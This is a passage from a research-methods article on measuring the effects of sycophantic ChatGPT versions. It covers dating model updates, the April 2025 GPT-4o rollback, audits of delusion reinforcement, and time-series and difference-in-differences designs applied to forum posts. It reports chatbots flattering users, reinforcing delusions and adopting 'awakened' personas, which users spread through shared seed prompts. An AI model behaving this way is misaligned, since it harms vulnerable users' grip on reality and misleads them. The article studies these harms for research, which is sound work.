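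### The April update, from testing to withdrawal

The sycophantic update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial to OpenAI individually, including new ways of using feedback and memory and more recent training data. A study of the update can therefore estimate their combined effect, but not the effect of any single change.

Before releasing the package, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour. The results were generally good, but none of the automated tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused mainly on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

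The fourth check was an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and how much people use the model. The results were favourable, and OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. Because of the test, some users had the flattering model before 24 April. OpenAI did not say how many, or for how long.

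The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its log entry for the update, OpenAI described better problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive, but did not mention praise or agreement. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a chatbot before a conversation begins. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the flattering model for two to four days before the prompt changed and for another day or two afterwards.

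OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, added details of the testing and training. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of shaping the model, while the second calls them an additional reward introduced with the April update. This difference matters for dating the exposure because, if OpenAI had used the ratings this way before the update, earlier versions may have been sycophantic for the same reason. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, took the second statement to mean that it had not.

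### The case for the March update

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, suggests that an earlier version started the surge. Lopez spent about a month searching by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She avoided using AI in case a chatbot sabotaged the work. By September 2025 she had recorded 115 cases and seen many more. She guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

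Lopez looked for cases in which a user adopts an "awakened" chatbot persona and begins to publish on its behalf, often about spirals and recursion. She found almost no examples from before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with ChatGPT. The increase came a few days after the update of 27 March and more than three weeks before the sycophantic update, so she considers the March update the more likely cause.

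Lopez dates the sycophantic release to 28 April, when OpenAI began to withdraw it. Her argument also holds with the actual release date, because both dates are too late to explain an increase at the start of the month. But a researcher who copied her date would count the days when the model was most flattering as the period before exposure.

Her survey is good evidence that the sycophantic update did not start the surge, but weaker evidence that the March update did. Many of the dates come from users' later accounts of when their chatbot awoke, and she did not publish weekly counts. She may also have missed earlier cases that used different vocabulary. When readers pointed to similar material from previous years, she replied that she meant only the full pattern, from awakening to publication.

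There is some evidence that the March version was already sycophantic. On 27 April, according to CTV News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that recent "updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". The log lists no other GPT-4o update between 27 March and 25 April, so he was probably including the March one. The March log entry, which describes the model as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, has no mention of flattery, but neither does the April entry.

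If the March version was already sycophantic, the rollback did not end the exposure. It returned users to that version, which most of them kept until August, apart from any changes that OpenAI did not announce. Comparing late April with May would therefore measure the difference between a very sycophantic model and a sycophantic one, and a small difference would not be evidence that sycophancy was harmless.

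The order in which people received the March update offers a way to test Lopez's explanation. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that free users would get it "over the next few weeks", so if the update caused the surge, cases should have increased first among paying users. Lopez does not report which users paid. The growth in AI-looking posts that prompted LessWrong's policy of 24 March started before the update, which counts somewhat against her explanation, though many of those posts may have had nothing to do with awakened chatbots.

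### Memory, new users, imitation and the press

Memory across chats arrived on 10 April, after the increase had begun. It is otherwise a plausible alternative explanation, because it lets a persona carry over from one conversation to the next, and some users thought it played a role. Lopez considers whether OpenAI had been testing it earlier, but doubts that a test would have included enough people. Memory could still have made existing cases last longer or become more serious.

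The staged release helps here too. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025) reported that subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area did not get the upgrade in April, and that free users everywhere had to wait until June. New cases among these people in April would show that the surge did not depend on the feature. The June release is less useful in Europe. According to The Decoder (2025), free users there had to respond to a prompt to activate the feature, while elsewhere it came on automatically for anyone who already used memory. Europeans who had it in June had therefore chosen it, and may have differed from those who declined.

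An influx of new users fits the timing better. Storyboard18 reports that image generation reached free users between 29 March and 1 April, exactly when Lopez saw cases increase. On 31 March, Altman announced that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today* (2025). In Lopez's typical case, the user's recent comments suggest a new interest in ChatGPT or AI, and she estimated that about 30% of the Reddit accounts were new. Both details fit an influx of new users, though someone with a new Reddit account may have used ChatGPT for years.

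A very large increase is harder to explain this way. Suppose the number of users grew by a quarter and the number of cases grew tenfold, while existing users remained as prone to the belief as before. For every 100 cases among existing users, there would be 900 among newcomers, even though there were only a quarter as many newcomers. Newcomers would therefore have to be 36 times as prone to the belief as existing users. If cases had only doubled, newcomers would have to be four times as prone, which is much more believable. Without weekly counts, we can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

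User numbers from different sources may also not be comparable. Interaksyon's *Ghibli effect* cites an estimate from Similarweb, a market research company, that average weekly users had passed 150 million in late March. A month later, OpenAI gave a figure of 500 million. The two companies use different methods, so the gap does not mean that ChatGPT more than tripled its users in April.

Imitation can produce a surge without any change to the model. Lopez found users sharing "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out an awakened persona in someone else's chatbot. She tried a few on GPT-5, and about half of her attempts worked. If five people had such a persona in the first week of March and the number doubled each week, there would be 80 by the end of the month and 160 a week later. An observer might not notice the growth until April and conclude that something had happened then.

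Imitation probably doesn't explain every case, because some users were upset to discover that others had the same supposedly private insights, which suggests they hadn't knowingly copied them. Researchers could search for the earliest appearance of each seed and separately count the users who had posted or mentioned one. The remaining cases would be better evidence about the model, although people can copy an idea without saying so. Imitation also makes it harder to date the end of an exposure, because a seed written with GPT-4o in May can work on another company's chatbot in October.

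Press coverage of delusions came too late to have started the surge. *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025), one of the first major reports, appeared in *Rolling Stone* on 4 May. It drew on a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", where many people described similar changes in their relatives and partners, according to a passage quoted by Mind Matters. The teacher who started the thread said her partner had become captivated by ChatGPT in "four or five weeks", as FlowingData quotes the article. If those weeks were over by 4 May, they began no later than 6 April, before both the new memory feature and the sycophantic update. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with Lopez's dates.

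Press coverage could have affected everything counted afterwards. Other outlets quickly repeated the story, including *Futurism* in Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*. Some readers would have recognised a relative in the story and posted about it, while others might have become more sceptical of their own chatbot. People who described their experience months later may also have dated it to April because they had read that something went wrong with ChatGPT that month.

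The rollback is especially hard to study because exposure to the most sycophantic version fell just as public attention rose. Fortune (2025) was reporting on ChatGPT's flattery by 1 May, days after OpenAI withdrew the update. A forum's total number of reports could stay the same if new cases fell while more people reported old ones.

To allow for this, researchers can compare a weekly count of news articles with the count of cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news stories, offers a starting point. Its searches of Google News combined terms for chatbots with terms such as "delusion", "psychosis" and "hospitalization", and covered articles from November 2022 onwards. Broad terms matter because "AI psychosis" became a common phrase only after the first reports, so searching for that phrase alone would make the coverage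 appear to start too late.

### What a version name leaves out

On 5 April 2025, two people could both have been using GPT-4o, one with the March update and the other still without it. Staged releases like this are common. OpenAI described GPT-5 in August 2025 as "slowly rolling out", and in June 2026 it released a change to memory to paying users in the United States first.

A single user's model could change within a day. Free users who reached their GPT-4o limit were moved to a smaller model, and OpenAI replaced that smaller model in May 2025. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT began to send sensitive parts of conversations to a different model than the user had selected. People in distress were the most likely to be switched, and they are also the people researchers studying delusions most need to classify correctly.

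A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without replacing the model. OpenAI did this on 27 April with an emergency change to the system prompt, and again in January 2026 with a change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Users can change the behaviour too, by choosing a personality or writing custom instructions. A forum post that reads only "I was using GPT-5" records none of these changes.

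OpenAI's log is also incomplete. It has a June 2025 entry for the withdrawal of a version of o4-mini that had been in use for less than a week, but no entry for that version's release. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the reasoning time for one setting of GPT-5.2, and it corrected the mistake more than three weeks later, on 4 February. These changes may not have affected sycophancy, but they show that a model can change without a dated announcement. After the April incident, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, so its log may be less complete for the period before May 2025.

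Developers can use models through an API, which lets their software send messages to a model. Some model names in the API refer to a fixed version, but others refer to whichever version OpenAI currently prefers. In October 2026, OpenAI still offered a name whose underlying model "will be regularly updated". A researcher who tests a model under such a name today may not be testing the version users had last month.

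### One name, opposite results

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these differences matter. It drew 14 opening messages about conspiracies, possible mania, pseudoscience and AI consciousness from Spiral-Bench, an automated test of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but was told not to steer the conversation there. The researchers tried each message with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

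For the website tests, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants then graded each reply for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the total strength per reply, averaged across conversations.

| | GPT-4o, website | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, website | GPT-5, API |
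|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 12.70 | 2.26 | 1.95 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Overt praise or sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| All protective behaviours | 2.39 | 0.29 | 3.22 | 5.05 |

GPT-4o's harmful score was about three times GPT-5's on the ChatGPT website and more than six times GPT-5's through the API. A researcher who used API scores to describe what ChatGPT users experienced would therefore have exaggerated the change between models. According to OpenAI's documentation, these API names correspond to the models in ChatGPT, but the website may add other instructions and safety filters.

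Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with the original Spiral-Bench results from mid-August, which used the same 14 openings. In August, GPT-5's harmful behaviour outweighed its protective behaviour by about ten to one. In October, under the same name, it showed more protective than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so the reversal is less likely to be due to a difference in how the two teams ran the test.

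The size of the reversal depends on the grader. GPT-5 itself graded the replies for this comparison, and its grades show an October imbalance about as large as the August one, in the opposite direction. The human graders' October scores, 5.05 and 1.95, give a ratio of only about 2.6 to one, and there are no human grades for August.

Kirgis and colleagues cite the reversal as a reason for more openness about model updates, but OpenAI may have announced the change that caused it. On 3 October, it began releasing an update that trained GPT-5 Instant, the version used for quick replies, to recognise distress and calm such conversations. The audit measured similar behaviour, and the API name was supposed to follow the version in ChatGPT. The exact dates of the October tests would help settle whether this update caused the reversal. Either way, a study that treats "GPT-5" as a single exposure from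 August onwards would combine two very different chatbots.

### Scoring each version

Researchers can give each version a sycophancy score instead of relying on names. They would hold the same set of conversations with the chatbot every week, through the website or app that people use, and save every reply. They would use several accounts, on free and paid plans and in different countries, to detect staged releases. A sudden change in the scores would also reveal an unannounced update.

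Test conversations need to be long enough to show how the chatbot behaves later on. In the audit, GPT-4o on the website suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often towards the end. A five-turn test would have made GPT-4o look more protective than GPT-5. Even 20 turns is short compared with the conversations in reported cases. Kirgis and colleagues also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which do not draw on memory, so the scores exclude any effect of memory. A fuller test would include accounts with weeks of saved conversations.

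Sycophancy is difficult to grade. The two assistants agreed on whether a reply contained it with a kappa of only 0.20, compared with 0.48 for reinforcing delusions and 0.73 for suggesting help. The audit's sycophancy category was also narrow, covering mainly open praise. A reply that accepts a user's false premise without a compliment would be scored under delusions instead, although it is sycophantic in the broader sense. Reporting several behaviours separately is safer than relying on one total. If a model does the grading, researchers should use a fixed version and regrade all the saved replies whenever they replace it. Otherwise, a change in the grader could look like a change in the chatbot.

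A forum's posters use many versions at once, so the average exposure on a given day is

exposure = sum over versions of (share of use × score).

If 90% of use in late August 2025 had been GPT-5 and 10% GPT-4o, the average of the audit's website scores would be 0.9 × 2.26 + 0.1 × 7.40, or about 2.8, down from 7.4 when everyone used GPT-4o. The shares are invented, and the scores come from October. The average also doesn't show that exposure would not have fallen for people who paid to keep GPT-4o. They may have been the most attached to it, so their cases could continue while the average dropped. Lopez saw the phenomenon cool in August, which she attributes to GPT-4o's removal, but she thought the number of cases was still growing, only more slowly.

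Scores for past versions are harder to obtain. The audit tested GPT-4o as it was in October 2025, and nobody outside OpenAI can now run the version released on 25 April. Dated chat logs are a partial substitute, but the chatbot's replies in them also depend on what each user wrote. OpenAI could provide the missing scores by running a standard test on the versions it has kept and publishing the results with each version's release date.

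The audit's scores also can't be applied to the 2026 models, since OpenAI removed both GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT that February. OpenAI's log describes later models only in general terms. GPT-5.2 Instant became "more conversational" in January 2026 and "more measured and grounded" in February, and in March GPT-5.3 Instant began giving fewer unnecessary caveats. Fewer caveats could mean less padding or fewer corrections of the user's mistakes. In August, OpenAI revised its guidance on how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, but the models may not behave as the guidance describes. This information is not enough to rank the 2026 versions by sycophancy, or to tell whether the decline in awakening posts that LessWrong's moderators noticed in spring 2026 followed a decline in exposure.

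## Before-and-after analysis around a model change

Once researchers have a date for a model change and a daily count of cases, they can compare the average count before and after the change. This comparison is misleading if cases were already rising. If posts rose steadily from 4 a day in March to 8 a day in May, the average would be higher after the April update even if the update had no effect. An interrupted time series accounts for this by extending the earlier trend past the date of the change and measuring how far the actual counts depart from it.

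### Level, trend, jump and change of trend

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out the method for people who evaluate health policies. With the correction in their 2020 *Corrigendum*, the equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X,

plus random variation from day to day. Its terms are:

- Y, the number of cases on day T, with days numbered from the start of the series;
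- T₀, the day of the change, and X, which is 0 before that day and 1 from then on;
- β₀, the level at the start;
- β₁, the trend, or how much the count rises each day before the change;
- β₂, the jump on the day of the change;
- β₃, the change of trend, or how much faster the count rises each day afterwards.

Suppose a queue starts at 5 posts a day and grows by 0.1 a day. On day 30 a new model adds a jump of 2 posts and raises the growth rate from 0.1 to 0.15 a day. By day 40 the old trend alone would have given 5 + 4 = 9 posts. The full equation gives 9 + 2 + 0.5 = 11.5, so the estimated effect on that day is 2.5 posts.

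The 2016 version of the equation had T where the corrected one has T − T₀. Its β₂ therefore measures the gap between the two trend lines on day 0 rather than day 30, which in this example gives 0.5 instead of 2. Anyone who copies the older equation can badly misjudge the jump.

The tutorial's worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. In 59 months of records, hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar events were 11% lower after the ban than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers had assumed an immediate change in level with no change in trend, because earlier evidence suggested that the short-term risks of smoke fade quickly. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend choosing the shape of the effect in advance, as in this example. A researcher who tries several shapes and keeps the best fit is more likely to mistake chance for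 an effect. The natural choice would be a temporary change in level for the April 2025 update and a lasting one for the replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5.

The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without the change, which nobody can check directly. Suppose weekly cases are 10, 14, 20 and 28, growing by about 40% a week. The same growth would bring 39 the next week, but a straight line through the four points predicts only 33. A researcher using the straight line would attribute six extra cases to the model change even if it had no effect. This error is a real danger in studying spring 2025, when cases were, by Adele Lopez's account, already surging before the sycophantic update. The assumption also fails if another event, such as a new feature or a burst of news coverage, happens on the same date.

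### Counts, neighbouring days and false dates

Daily case counts are small whole numbers, so researchers usually replace the straight-line equation with a count model. The most common is Poisson regression, which uses the same terms but predicts the logarithm of the expected count. A jump then multiplies the expected count instead of adding to it. If β₂ is 0.405, expected cases rise by a factor of exp(0.405), or about 1.5. The trend becomes steady percentage growth, which would have fitted the four weeks above. Researchers can also include the total number of first posts. The model then describes the share of posts that are cases, so a busy week isn't mistaken for an outbreak.

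A Poisson model assumes that a count's variance, which measures how much it fluctuates, equals its average. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call over-dispersion. For example, one popular thread about awakened chatbots might bring ten people to a forum on the same day. Ignoring over-dispersion makes the results look more precise than they are. Researchers can scale up the margins of error or use a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation.

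Neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other, because the same thread or news story keeps bringing people in. This autocorrelation makes four busy days in a row weaker evidence than four busy days scattered over a month. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and fades steadily after that, the total over four days has about twice the variance it would have if the days were independent. Researchers can widen the margins of error to allow for this. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in a Chinese city, did so with the standard Newey–West correction. It also estimated the jump and change of trend for the COVID-19 measures of January 2020 separately from those for the vaccine policy. An analysis of ChatGPT could treat the memory upgrade of 10 April 2025 in the same way, although two changes only a fortnight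 apart are much harder to separate.

A useful check is to repeat the analysis with a false date, when nothing relevant happened. *Environmental Regulation and Chronic Conditions* estimated the effect of a Chinese clean-air policy on disease, then repeated the estimate with false start dates six months and a year earlier. The false dates produced only small, non-significant effects, as expected.

When an event is short, researchers can test many false dates. For the sycophantic update, a researcher could calculate how far the count exceeded the trend from Friday 25 to Monday 28 April, then repeat the calculation for the same four days in each of the previous 20 weeks. If the update had no effect and the weeks were otherwise comparable, the real dates would have a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest excess. This test needs no assumption about the variance, since the earlier weeks show how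 much the count normally fluctuates. A large excess in early April would suggest that something else was already driving cases up, possibly the March update.

### How large a rise four days could reveal

The LessWrong queue, with an average of about 8 relevant posts a day, gives a sense of what a forum could detect. The calculation has four steps:

1. In four days, the forum would expect 8 × 4 = 32 posts without any effect.
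2. Under a Poisson model, the variance is also 32, so the standard deviation is √32, or about 5.7 posts.
3. To keep false alarms to 5%, the usual test requires a count at least 1.96 standard deviations from the expected one. Here that means about 43 posts or more.
4. An effect that raised the average to exactly 43 would pass the test only about half the time. To pass 80% of the time, the average has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher.

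The total is 2.8 standard deviations, or about 16 extra posts, a rise of 50% from 8 posts a day to 12. If the variance is four times the mean, the standard deviation doubles to 11.3, and the rise has to be about 32 posts, or 100%.

In general,

smallest rise detected reliably ≈ 2.8 × √(variance-to-mean ratio / expected count).

| | Expected posts | Rise needed, variance equal to mean | Rise needed, variance four times the mean |
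|---|---|---|---|
| Four days at 2 a day | 8 | 100% | 200% |
| Four days at 8 a day | 32 | 50% | 100% |
| Four weeks at 8 a day | 224 | 19% | 37% |
| Sixty days at 8 a day | 480 | 13% | 26% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. A higher average also brings more variation, which raises the requirements for four days at 8 a day to about 53% and 112%. The calculation also treats the normal rate as known, but a real study has to estimate it from earlier days. The average of 8 comes from June 2025. If LessWrong was receiving only 2 such posts a day in April, even a doubling would have been hard to detect.

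Researchers can get more exact figures by generating thousands of artificial series with a known jump, running the planned analysis on each and counting how often it finds the jump. *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* provides programs for doing this with count data. Linden (2025) simulated series of 10 to 100 time points in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* and found that effects had to be larger to be detected when the series was shorter, autocorrelation was higher, or the change came well before or after the midpoint.

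Such a calculation is most useful before anyone looks at the results. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* warns that a non-significant result from a study with too little data does not necessarily mean there was no effect. If the April update had increased cases by 30%, an analysis of LessWrong's queue would probably have missed the increase.

### When people post weeks later

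The calculation so far assumes that people post as soon as the chatbot affects them. In the typical course that Adele Lopez describes, about a month passes first. The expected number of extra posts on a given day is therefore a sum over all earlier days:

extra posts today = sum over k of (extra beliefs that began k days ago × share of those believers who post after k days).

Suppose the update increased the number of new believers by half for four days, and that this eventually produced 16 extra posts. If everyone waited exactly 30 days to post, the spike would be just as high but would appear in late May, where a researcher who knew the delay could look for it. If the extra posts were instead spread evenly over the following eight weeks, they would add fewer than 0.3 a day to the usual 8. The eight-week total would rise from 448 to 464, but chance alone typically moves such a total by 21.

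With this delay, reliable detection would require about 59 extra posts, even if the variance equalled the mean. To produce that many, the update would have had to nearly triple the number of new believers during its four days, or increase it almost fivefold if the variance were four times as large. A flat series after 25 April is therefore very weak evidence that the update was harmless.

A sharp rise in posts on the weekend of the update could come from complaints, jokes and screenshots of absurd praise rather than from more delusions. Such posts appear within hours, whereas a manifesto about a conscious machine usually takes longer. Coders would need to separate the two kinds of post before anyone interpreted the rise.

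Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend the method for outcomes that change quickly or after a well-defined delay. In the smoking example, heart attacks meet this condition, but lung cancer does not, because it can develop many years after exposure. For lung cancer, they suggest studying an intermediate outcome, such as how many people smoke. For chatbots, an intermediate outcome could be the amount of praise in shared conversations, which should change as soon as the model does. A change in praise would show that the update reached users, but not that it changed their beliefs.

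Researchers can also date each case by when the belief began instead of when the post appeared. They can often find this date in attached chat logs, and some posters mention the date of their first strange conversation. The researchers would then have to wait several months before counting cases, or they would miss people who became convinced in April but had not yet posted.

### Why a withdrawal can be cleaner than a launch

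A launch often reaches users in stages and attracts publicity and new users, and the first people to try a model may be unusually keen on chatbots. A withdrawal mainly affects people who were already using the model, whether or not they want it. If a company removes a model for everyone on the same day, a change in its users' behaviour is less likely to reflect who chose to switch.

A permanent withdrawal also gives researchers more data than a four-day update. They can leave out the first few weeks, when people may still be posting about beliefs that began under the old model, and study the next two months. With 60 days of data at 8 posts a day, they could detect a change as small as about 13%, or 26% with the larger variance (see table). If they estimate the normal rate from 60 earlier days, the smallest detectable changes rise to about 18% and 36%, and somewhat more if they also have to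 estimate a trend.

The strongest evidence of an effect would be a rise in cases when a company releases a flattering model and a fall when it withdraws the model, since few other causes would start and stop on the same dates. Only new cases should fall, because someone who became convinced in May that GPT-4o was conscious may still believe it after OpenAI removes the model.

GPT-4o's withdrawals fell short of this ideal. OpenAI partly reversed the first within days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the final retirement, in February 2026, came with about two weeks' notice, which gave users time to protest or switch early. Researchers would therefore need to allow for a change at the announcement as well as at the retirement. By then, emotional conversations were also being switched to other models, which may have reduced exposure to GPT-4o among the people of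 most interest.

Some users interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also said they had copied their companions' saved memories and instructions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer. Others used familiar phrases to try to bring back the old personality in the new model. Withdrawing GPT-4o may therefore have reduced these users' exposure to sycophancy less than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would suggest.

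Removing a model people love causes grief and protest, which complicates a before-and-after comparison. Forum posts may become sadder and more emotional after a withdrawal even if the new model is better for users. This distress doesn't show whether the old model was good for them, because people who lost a dependable source of comfort and people whom flattery had made dependent could write similar posts. Claims that the model is conscious might also increase, because users can argue that GPT-4o should be kept because it has a soul.

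### The #Keep4o protest

The protest posts show what users said they had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and looked for signs of practical dependence, such as using GPT-4o in a creative business, and of emotional attachment, such as calling it a friend.

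About 27% of the posts expressed attachment and 13% practical dependence, with 6% expressing both. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Among the 31 posts that used the strongest language about being forced to switch, 52% made claims about rights, which Lai treats as suggestive because the group is so small.

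The collection begins with the withdrawal, so it contains no earlier posts for a before-and-after comparison. People who use a protest hashtag are also unlikely to represent ChatGPT users in general, and the average account contributed almost four posts. The results are evidence that some users were attached to GPT-4o and resented having no choice. They don't show whether sycophancy caused the attachment, because Lai did not measure how sycophantic the chatbot had been towards any user.

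Wu's much larger collection of 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 has the same limitation. Every post uses the #keep4o hashtag, so the collection can show how the protest developed but not how users talked about GPT-4o before they were at risk of losing it.

### Companion users before and after GPT-5

Lee and colleagues collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments from before and after GPT-5's release on the companion forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and fitted an interrupted time series with a break at the release. They scored the language using a list of words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant a word is) and dominance (how much control it conveys). They also used software to sort the discussions into topics.

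Tone changed little immediately after the model change, but the trends in valence and dominance both reversed. On a scale from 0 to 1, valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00033 a day, or about 0.02 over two months. Dominance had been rising by 0.00004 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00015 a day. The mix of topics changed more. Posts sharing pictures and other creative work became roughly 0.7 standard deviations less common, and reactions to model changes became 0.85 standard deviations more common.

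Any much-discussed update would produce an immediate jump in talk about model changes, so the jump does little to support Lee and colleagues' argument that GPT-5 likely caused the slower changes too. The gradual decline in tone could also have come from later events, especially the switching of emotional conversations to other models, which ChatGPT's head confirmed in late September. Discussions of this switching were among the most negative in the collection.

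The way the researchers gathered posts may also have contributed. Reddit's data service limited each request to 1,000 posts, so they took the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added more from the users they had found. They collected the data between October and December 2025, so the newest posts were mostly from after GPT-5's release, while earlier posts were more likely to have been included because they were popular. If members tend to upvote cheerful pictures of their companions, the earlier period would look happier than it was.

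The time series is evidence about attachment. The word scores measure mood, which has no fixed relation to sycophancy. A few of the 43 survey respondents welcomed the change, and one described their companion as "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". That comment is directly about sycophancy, but it is one person's opinion of the chatbot, not a measured change in belief.

### Nineteen disruptions and a forecast

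A single withdrawal may coincide with another event, so it helps to study several. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) compiled 30 occasions on which a company changed, restricted or shut down a chatbot that people used for companionship. Nineteen had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. The researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 related forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. Software classified each post and comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal expression and loneliness, and scored the emotional tone of any language about grief.

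To estimate what would have happened without each disruption, they combined the forum's earlier trend with changes in three forums that the event should not have affected, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. In words, their equation is

expected expression = usual level + old trend + adjustment for the other forums + jump + change of trend × days since the event.

If anxiety rose on the mental health forum in the same week, the forecast for the companion forum could rise too, and only anxiety above that forecast would count as an effect. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of possible values for each term and uses the data to narrow them. It analyses all the events together, so data from the other events inform the estimate for an event with noisy data.

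After an average disruption, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose immediately by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal expression by 11.5%. These increases are relative, so if 2% of posts had shown suicidal expression before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The plausible range for anxiety was from almost no change to a 21% rise, and for suicidal expression from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

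The immediate rise in suicidal expression was larger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play. Compared with other disruptions, the odds rose by a further 46% (plausible range 10% to 91%). Loneliness followed a similar pattern, and it also rose more where the company gave users no practical help with the change, such as a way to export their conversations.

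These estimates probably overstate the effect of an ordinary product change, because the researchers included only events that drew a documented negative reaction or cut off users' access entirely. The classifiers could also misclassify dramatic language about a chatbot's "death" as a user's own suicidal thoughts. Do and colleagues note that they measured changes in what communities posted, not in individuals' mental health.

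The study is good evidence that losing a companion is followed by more expressions of distress, but it provides little evidence about sycophancy. Its 30 events include the April 2025 update, which increased sycophancy, and GPT-4o's removal that August, which reduced it. An average across such events could be close to zero even if sycophancy had a large effect. Do and colleagues classified the update as a change that left the relationship intact and the removal as one that broke it, so their comparison between types of event is about losing a companion rather than about sycophancy.

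Their 14-day window is also too long to isolate the April update, because it would combine the effects of the flattering model, its withdrawal and the first major press report on chatbot delusions. Because the statistical model pools information across events, an estimate for April alone would also partly reflect changes to other companies' chatbots. To study sycophancy with the same data, researchers could group the events by whether they made a chatbot more or less flattering, and count new claims of awakened machines or great discoveries as well as distress.

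## Choosing a comparison group

An interrupted time series assumes that the old trend would have continued without the model change. Researchers can check this assumption with a comparison group of users who experienced the same news coverage and growth in chatbot use, but not the model change. Any shift in that group's data roughly reflects the effect of those other events. Lee and colleagues had no such group for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. A forum about a companion chatbot that did not change on 7 August 2025 could have helped them determine whether members' mood declined because of GPT-5 or for some other reason.

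### Four numbers and one assumption

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group over the same period. For example, researchers could count claims that a machine has awakened, per 10,000 posts, among ChatGPT users and among users of a chatbot that did not change.

| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 10 | 18 | +8 |
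| Users of the other chatbot | 8 | 12 | +4 |

Claims rose by 8 among ChatGPT users after the update and by 4 among people who never received it, so the estimated effect is 8 − 4 = 4. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 8 to the update. ChatGPT users made more such claims to begin with, but the subtraction removes any difference that stays constant.

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the update, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the update. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this can't prove it, since something else may have affected only one group on the day of the update.

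"The same amount" can mean the same absolute change or the same percentage change. Claims in the comparison group rose by 4, or 50%. If ChatGPT users' claims had also grown by 50%, they would have reached 15, and the estimated effect would be 3 instead of 4. Researchers should choose between absolute and percentage changes before they see the results. The choice matters less when the groups start at similar levels.

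### Matching users of AI companions

Researchers use matching to find groups that start out alike. They pair or group exposed people with unexposed people who behaved similarly in the past. When there are hundreds of characteristics to match on, researchers often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with a given history belongs to the exposed group.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used matching to study Reddit users of Replika, a companion chatbot. They searched a Replika forum for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep", and dated each person's exposure from their first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums. They then collected everything the person had posted on Reddit in the year before and after that date.

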